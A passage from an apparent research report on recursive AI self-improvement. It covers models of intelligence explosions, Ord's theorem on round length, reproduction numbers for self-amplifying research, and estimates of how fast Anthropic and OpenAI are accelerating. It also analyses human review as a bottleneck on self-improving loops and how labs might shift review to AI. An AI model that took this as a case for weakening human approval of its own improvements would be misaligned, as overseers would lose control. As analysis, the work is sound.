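The 124-fold increase probably overstates how much labour OpenAI gained, because the typical researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026. OpenAI reports that by mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, total labour would have been roughly four times that of people alone. The number of experiments also doesn't measure their quality. However, OpenAI had more chips by then, so the agents may not have caused all of the 1.6-fold increase.

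Naam also argues that adding agents speeds up work more than it helps solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviewed, adding agents soon stopped helping with harder problems, while forecasts of an explosion assume that the gains continue. An obvious counterexample is OpenAI's use of a large swarm of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But that success is only weak evidence that a swarm could overcome a shortage of experiments, because agents working on a proof don't need to train a large model to find out whether an idea works.

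Lambert's objections in Interconnects concern the work that people still do. He expects agents to be very good at improving one measurement at a time, but says the best researchers combine many ideas without letting them interfere with each other. He says more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance. He also uses Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", which is that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

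The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends the opposite view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI is still worse than people at most things, but argues that AI research has unusually good measurements, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Discoveries also apply beyond the problem they were meant for. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation. Patel's own study found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better designs did, and that the data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Both are jobs for AI researchers rather than experts in other subjects, so AI might take them over fairly early.

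Patel's examples support the view that AI can do a large share of research. They are weaker evidence against Lambert's point about combining improvements, because a useful measurement for each part does not show whether the parts will work together.

Lambert adds that people at AI companies will keep deciding who gets the chips. A company may let agents freely run small optimisations, which cost less than $1 million a day, but he doubts that any company would give AI billions of dollars' worth of computing power to run experiments from start to finish. Unlike a shortage of chips, this limit depends on executives' choices and could disappear quickly.

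### When reviewers are the scarce input

Requiring people to approve every change to a tool deliberately creates a bottleneck, even if AI could do the reviewing. In Tadepalli's model, if a company permanently reserved a fixed share of research for people, μ would have no further effect. The capability condition would then fail, and there could be no software intelligence explosion however efficient the AI became.

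More code cannot make up for a missing approval, so a σ near 0 fits this case better than 0.61. The ceiling could still be high. If reviewing made up 10% of all research work, the company could do at most ten times as much research as its people could without AI, enough to fit a decade of research at the old pace into one year. The tool's curve would be flatter than a seed AI's in that its growth rate would eventually fall, but it might be very steep before then.

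Reviewers also limit the number of changes more than how useful each one is. If the tool gets better at picking out its best proposals, a team may still approve only ten a day, but each could be far more useful than before.

People already struggle to direct many agents at once. Lambert describes researchers who get a lot out of three or four agents, and sometimes out of 30 or 40, but doubts that many people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

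A company can double the ceiling by doubling its number of reviewers or by halving the share of work reserved for them. If it had already cut that share from 10% to 5%, cutting it to 2.5% would double the ceiling again, as would each further halving.

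## How long one round of improvement takes

Human review limits how much a company can change in each round of improvement and makes each round longer. The length matters because gains compound. If every round makes a system 10% better, a year of monthly rounds makes it 3.1 times as good, compared with 1.1 times for a single round that takes the whole year.

Ord calls the length of one full round the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that researchers modelling self-improvement have neglected it, even though it determines whether an intelligence explosion could become infinitely steep.

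### What continuous equations leave out

Someone has to test a better algorithm, and perhaps train a new model with it, before it makes the AI researchers more productive, so capability rises in steps. Jones's law leaves out this delay. It is a differential equation, which describes change at every instant, so when economists apply it to AI, a better algorithm makes the researchers more productive the moment they discover it.

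Very short steps make little difference. If a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, and Ord notes that people often can't hear steps that short. The steps in AI improvement can be much longer, because training a leading model takes months.

Suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If every gain takes effect immediately, A passes every finite number before the end of the first year. If the gains take effect only once a year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the next four. The second curve is still very steep, but it stays finite at every date.

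The first curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that capability grows without limit as a particular date approaches. The second is only faster than exponential, so its percentage growth rate keeps rising. A system that grows by 10% in its first month, 20% in its second and 30% in its third is also faster than exponential. If the pattern continued, the system would be about 310 times as capable after one year and 80 million times after two, but it would never reach an asymptote.

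The usual equations make these two kinds of growth look the same. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that if capability grows at a rate equal to itself raised to any power above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date. With a power of 1.1 this happens at time 10, and with 1.01 at time 100. He also found a narrow range in between, where the rate is capability multiplied by roughly its own logarithm and growth is faster than exponential but does not become infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this in-between kind of growth becomes the normal case once each round takes time.

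In the earlier loop with returns to research of 1.2, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes about 7% less time than the one before. All the doublings together therefore take about 15 years, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. From the 22nd onwards, each doubling takes less than three months. The equation does not show whether a company could train new models quickly enough to keep up.

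### Ord's theorem

Ord writes Tₙ for the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ for the capability it adds. Capability reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if, both of these are true:

- The round times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the times taken by successive rounds add up to infinity, the loop can complete only a finite number of rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the round times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and capability passes every finite level within that period.

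An endless series of improvement rounds can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take two years in total. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also get shorter, but their total grows without limit, and larger gains per round would not make it finite.

Ord illustrates the second case with a loop whose nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. This loop has no asymptote, but a loop whose nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability does have one.

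In practice, the loop without the asymptote would be far more alarming. If both loops start at a capability of 1, the one without the asymptote passes a number with more than 600 digits in just over two years. The other reaches only about 226 after 90 years and becomes infinite about a decade later. The theorem therefore shows whether a curve has an asymptote, but not how soon the loop becomes dangerous.

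Doubling time is a poor substitute for generation time. A loop that doubles capability every second and one that quadruples it every two seconds have the same doubling time. If a loop's rounds always take a year but each round adds more doublings than the last, its doubling time falls towards zero, but the loop can never reach an asymptote.

The theorem also partly resolves the earlier problem with scales. A logarithmic scale can turn an exponential curve into a straight line, but it cannot remove an asymptote, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Other changes of scale can remove one. For example, if an AI stops making mistakes on some kind of task, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. Ord warns that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete behaves somewhat like time between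 mistakes, so even an infinite value would not mean infinite intelligence.

### A minimum time per round

In Chalmers's speed explosion, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. This meets both of Ord's conditions. Ord uses the same numbers in a simplified version of the model from Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985).

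In Solomonoff's version, the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research, and every two years once AI has doubled the size of the research community. More money buys more AI researchers, who make computing cheaper still. He calculated that the equations would reach infinity after about 4.6 years if a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, as much capacity as all human computer scientists together. With a tenth of that spending they would take 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years.

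Solomonoff wrote that a result of infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He thought it more realistic to expect the research community to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that a singularity does not require computers to improve as fast as Solomonoff assumed. In one of his models, computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate that depends on their total power. If that power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If it grows with the square of knowledge, for instance because computers become both faster and more numerous, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date.

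None of these models has an asymptote if rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum length. The table shows the example in which rounds take two years, then one year, then six months, with and without such a minimum.

| Time since the start | No minimum | Minimum of three months | Minimum of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 | 4 |
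| 4 years | Infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 years | – | 512 | 16 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 | 32 |

If each round takes at least three months, capability is only 32 times its starting level at year four and then grows 16-fold every year. The curves with and without this minimum are identical for the first three years and nine months, so nobody could tell from data from that period whether a minimum existed.

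A minimum round length keeps growth in capability manageable only if that minimum is long. If rounds could shrink to a day, capability would be about 2,000 times its starting level by year four and would then double every day.

### How short rounds could get

The length of one round of improvement varies widely across AI development. Ord roughly estimates seconds for redesigning the software around a model, months for improving pretraining, and decades for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

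Loops that rewrite an agent's software have taken hours per round in practice, because the system has to test each change. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed about four hours per round, and Weco's AIDE² about two hours per rewrite. These loops are still faster than pretraining, but Ord expects them to run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same.

Pretraining is the most obvious obstacle to shorter rounds. In 2025, training a leading model took about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because a company can use better algorithms to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the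 same time.

Leaving aside the need to retrain, Forethought's central estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Keeping training in step with the faster pace requires one more doubling of efficiency, so the pace takes about 20% longer to double. In an extreme scenario where one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough, the need to retrain raises the number to two.

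For those figures, Forethought assumed that companies shorten training gradually as progress speeds up. It also modelled a sudden start, in which AI automates all AI research while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
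|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 (with a faster start) | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles or triples the time. Some improvements, such as better prompting, fine-tuning and cheaper ways of running a model, don't require retraining and could shorten the delay.

Forethought's argument depends on training runs continuing to get shorter. Trammell argues that they may not be able to do so indefinitely, because many computations in a run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires faster chips or some other technical advance. By Ord's theorem, any minimum length for a round would prevent the infinities in the table, though efficiency might already be enormous by the time rounds reached that minimum.

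### From human speed to machine speed

Ord expects that an explosion could go through several phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a limit.

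Suppose each round of improvement increases capability by 25%. With one round a year, capability grows by 25% a year. If automation gradually shortens rounds to a month, the annual growth rate rises until capability is growing almost 15-fold a year, and the rate then stays constant.

This sequence assumes that every round adds the same percentage. If research gets harder and later rounds add less, growth after automation would be slower than exponential. Capability could also level off long before any ultimate limit on intelligence, for example because data are scarce in some fields or because the kind of chip or neural network in use can't be improved much further.

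Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote unless we already know the form of the equation. Someone who observed only the period of rising growth rates, for example, might fit a curve that runs to infinity. Evidence about how short rounds could become would help, which is one reason he wants AI companies to report their generation times.

He also stresses that progress could be dangerously fast even without an asymptote. If automation made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the curve would keep its shape, but a decade of progress would take one year.

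### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Ord's theorem describes where a loop could end up if it ran forever. Burtsev asks what happens to a small extra gain in a loop that is already running, and whether later rounds enlarge it or let it fade. His answer depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa ÷ σ

As before, a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ (operational closure) is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system. The denominator, σ, is the hardening of the research frontier: how much the same improvement reduces the productivity of further research by using up easier ones. (It has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution.)

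Suppose a gain could make later research 10% more productive, 60% of that benefit reaches the next system, and the remaining improvements become 4% harder to find. The benefit that carries over is 6%, so R is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5, and the loop amplifies itself. If the improvements became 8% harder to find, R would be 0.75 and the extra gain would fade.

More chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing R. They make AI's gains arrive sooner, but they also use up the easier improvements sooner, and in Burtsev's basic model the two effects cancel. A company can therefore progress very quickly with an R of 0.5.

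METR calls what happens above a closely related threshold "self-sustaining acceleration". Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point on a capability index raises research productivity by about 9%, and that 15% is needed to reach the threshold. This would correspond to an R of about 0.6.

A self-amplifying loop can look ordinary at first. How fast an extra gain grows depends on R, the pace of research, and the delay before an improvement in AI makes later research more productive. Suppose the delay is six months and a year's progress uses up enough easy improvements to make the same research effort 63% less productive. If R is 1.1, an extra gain takes almost 11 years to double, which is too slow to notice easily in a few years of noisy test results.

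If R is 2, the extra gain doubles in about 16 months. Ten times as much research throughput would cut this to about seven months, but no amount could cut it below six months, which is the length of the delay. This is because the growth rate of the extra gain approaches ln R ÷ τ as throughput rises, where τ is the delay and ln is the natural logarithm. With R still at 2, the gain could double in less than six months only if the delay were shorter.

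Burtsev simulated several loops, each with a six-month delay. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast. He set the version without feedback to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. The highest values of R in the table follow from his settings.

| Highest value of R | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 72 |
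| 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even feedback far too weak to amplify itself brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the third row, R rises slightly above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, so the feedback stops amplifying itself before the most dramatic progress begins. Each simulation has a fixed limit on capability, and R falls as research approaches it. A breakthrough that raised the limit could push R back above 1.

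In the last row, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in less time than the six-month delay. This is possible because earlier gains have already made research extremely fast, and the delay only limits how quickly new gains feed back into research.

### Loops that run through several laboratories

Laboratories also learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use the same tools. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 on its own, and each point it gains also adds 0.5 points at the other in the next round. If both gain an extra point, each gains 1.2 points in the next round, 0.7 from its own work and 0.5 from the other's. The gains grow by 20% a round, although they would fade at either laboratory alone.

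Burtsev compared three imaginary networks of laboratories. In the closed network, laboratories shared little, and the leader had an R of exactly 1. In the open network, every laboratory had an R below 1 but shared its advances widely. The open network took 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, while the closed one took 6.1 years, even though the open network put in 20% less research effort. The third network, made up of competing blocs, put in 20% more effort than the closed one but had slower transfer of ideas. It reached AGI first and then needed about 4.4 years to reach superintelligence. These figures also depend on settings that Burtsev chose for illustration.

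### What human review changes

If people must approve every new version of a tool, each round takes at least as long as their review. A tool that needs a month of review can go through at most 12 rounds a year, however fast its training becomes. Ord's theorem implies that its capability can never reach a vertical asymptote. Its growth could still be faster than exponential, because a limit on the number of rounds does not limit how much each round adds.

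In Burtsev's model, review lengthens the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. Suppose R is 2, so an extra gain doubles each round. If the delay is one month without review and review adds two more, the gain could double at most once every three months instead of every month. But if reviewers approve the same changes that would have gone through without them, R stays at 2 and the loop still amplifies itself.

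Review changes R if it changes how much of each gain reaches the next system. If R is 2, reviewers would have to block more than half of each gain to stop the loop from amplifying itself. Reviewers who catch bad changes early could raise R.

The delay may also change. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code with AI. If proposals keep arriving faster than people can read them, the wait gets longer. A company can respond by leaving more of the review to AI. Anthropic already has Claude read proposed changes to its code, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

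Slow review at one laboratory may also do little to slow the others. If the other laboratories form a self-amplifying network without it, they can continue the loop at their own faster pace, and the slower laboratory can still adopt their discoveries.

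## How fast AI research is accelerating in 2026

Anthropic produces more code with AI, but writing code is only one step in building models, so the extra code doesn't prove that its models are improving faster. In 2026 several groups tried to measure how much faster models are improving. Their estimates range from about 10% faster to seven times as fast, partly because they used different scales.

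### The same progress on different scales

In chess, the Elo rating system turns a difference in strength into odds of winning. A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of ten to one. The table, which ignores draws, tracks an imaginary chess program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points every year.

| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
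|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in Elo points | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Odds of winning | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 10 | 18 |
| Share of games won | 50% | 64% | 76% | 85% | 91% | 95% |

Progress is linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured in the odds of winning. The share of games won has nearly stopped rising by year five.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, can also make progress look much steeper than accuracy does. Suppose an AI has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. If that chance falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, while its time horizon rises from under seven hours to 69 hours to 693. If it made no fatal mistakes, its accuracy would be 100% and its time horizon would be infinite, which is the problem Ord warned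 about.

A sudden bend in a curve is better evidence of acceleration than a gradual one. If the chess program suddenly doubled its yearly gain to 200 Elo points, its odds of winning and its share of games won would also start rising twice as fast at that moment. Any smooth change of scale preserves the ratio of the slopes just before and just after the bend, but researchers can only measure average slopes over months, and the ratio of those averages can change with the scale.

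### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of acceleration at an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

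The main measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

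METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's two guesses into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone.

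Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect details that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material. METR also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the matter.

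Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of this account gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used one of the indicators in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

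The published scores might show a single jump instead of a steeper slope. Claude Mythos, a new and more capable line of models, arrived in spring 2026. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but he argues that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule this out. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. If so, progress has still accelerated, but by less than 1.9 times.

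### Cotra's inference

Doubling overall progress may require researchers to work much more than twice as fast, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

The first step separates software from chips. Cotra treats an AI's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are software improvements that get more out of each chip. Capability's growth rate is then roughly the sum of the other two growth rates. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and only software has sped up, software must now improve three times as fast for capability growth to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to two to three times because METR was unsure how large the speed-up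 was and how much of it came from AI.

This step depends on two assumptions. The first is that compute kept growing at its old rate. If compute growth had risen by half, software would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast in the half-and-half case. The second is that each point on the capability index represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. If a point at the top of the scale now takes a smaller gain, the index could rise twice as fast without software improving twice as fast.

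In the second step, Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to produce a given speedup in software progress. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and combine according to a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, which has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. The speed of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to make software progress two to three times as fast with the same chips.

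This step is the most fragile because nobody knows σ for AI research. The table repeats Cotra's calculation with other values of σ, using the formula from the discussion of computing bottlenecks and giving labour and compute equal weight.

| σ | Labour speed-up needed for software to improve twice as fast | Labour speed-up needed for software to improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 times | 6 times |
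| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | More than 20 times |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

If σ is as low as 0.5, faster researchers could not have caused the measured acceleration. So if METR's finding is right about AI's role, it is some evidence against a very low σ.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI contributed much, companies kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months, researchers may need to be about ten times as fast, though she calls the number very uncertain.

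The last step would fail if AI had opened up a new supply of easy ideas, or if the speed-up had come from one or two discoveries that made later work easier. It would add little if the acceleration was too recent to have used up many of the easy ideas.

Cotra compares research going ten times as fast to a time warp in which a researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. This is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people duplicate work and have to coordinate. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved a tenfold speedup by hiring any number of people.

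Under Cotra's assumptions, if software and chips contribute equally to progress, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to double its overall pace. To double it again, software would have to improve at seven times its original pace, which would require researchers to work 49 times as fast as they originally did, even if ideas got no harder to find. Cotra still considers rapid compounding a reasonable default expectation, because each better model could speed researchers up further. Such compounding depends on whether AI's help grows faster than these requirements.

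### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra notes is close to her estimate. The figures Anthropic published in *When AI builds itself* are lower or measure something narrower.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier result | Later result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) | Counts lines, not their value |
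| How much faster Claude can make a small training program run | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | People set the goal and the test |
| How often Claude suggests a better next step than the researcher took | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Another copy of Claude judged success |

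A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the training program four times as fast, so Claude is already far better than people at that task. It cannot yet choose research goals as well as people can. Of these measures, only the comparison of next steps tests research judgment, and Anthropic selected its 129 cases because the human choice had room for improvement.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. As in Epoch AI's test of invented training methods,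 the agents' results depend heavily on how much of the research people have done before the agents start.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) finds that if each line is as useful as before, the increase implies that researchers are more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. He presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

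In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because an engineer who produces four times as much code may still spend just as long in meetings or waiting for experiments.

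Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised the size and wording of a similar survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and noted that earlier research had found such answers poorly calibrated. The agreement between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the staff's twelvefold one therefore carries little weight.

Experiments should be more reliable, but they have become harder to run. METR found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 20% longer to complete their tasks. It began a larger experiment in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the result. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate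 its effect. Some developers who did take part ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Unlike most test scores, it is not about to reach its limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so companies should track pretraining loss together. He published OpenAI's record even though it shows competitors where the company stands.

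overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity is a standard form of the loss, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a similar surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

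In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies use more compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

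The sevenfold figure does not mean that OpenAI's models were gaining ability seven times as fast, because the earlier line is unusually flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later stages of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining.

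Nobody knows how to predict a model's abilities from its loss. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov compared models with published weights to estimate how much progress the loss leaves out. Ivanov found that capability scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov is not sure of, about half of recent progress would not show up in the loss.

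Ord worries that the bend in OpenAI's curve comes from the measurement. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. That change came well before February 2026, so it could distort the earlier slope but could not alone explain the later fall. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small. Newer models may also have trained on more code like it, which would lower their loss on this sample more than on other text.

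In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on capability. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but lists drawbacks to using it as a limit, including that it misses reinforcement learning.

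### Rival explanations

More computing power is the simplest explanation for the change other than AI-driven progress. METR is confident that compute does not explain the change at Anthropic, and some public evidence supports that view. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said people overestimate how much compute its models need. 机器之心 quotes him as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But that figure covers only single training runs, and a company could have used far more compute on the experiments that preceded them. The case is weaker for OpenAI, because its loss record alone does not distinguish the effects of better software from those of larger training runs.

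A change in how companies use compute could also steepen a curve temporarily. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so companies could increase that amount quickly. In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. METR's figures for Anthropic show no such slowdown up to October 2026, but the predicted period lasts until the end of 2027.

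Better data could lower the loss without better algorithms. That would count as AI improving AI if a company's models had filtered old text or written new examples, because later models could do the same job better. A gain from buying a large archive of code wouldn't count, and it would be hard to repeat.

Companies may also have become better at training for the tests. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, starting around when reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, followed a single straight line. Those tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning had not focused on. Anthropic's index has a similar weakness, because METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train on. Time horizons and capability indices draw on similar kinds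 of tests, so an acceleration in both is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

A total can accelerate even when none of its parts does, if the faster-growing parts come to make up more of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout that time, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

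Anthropic has a financial interest in how people see its progress. It published *When AI builds itself* as it prepared to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw in it "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". But the company also has reasons to play down its speed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down while METR's team was at work. Evidence that Anthropic itself was speeding up made that call awkward. METR is funded by donations and has no shares to sell, so its estimate is more credible than Anthropic's, but it relied on data that Anthropic supplied.

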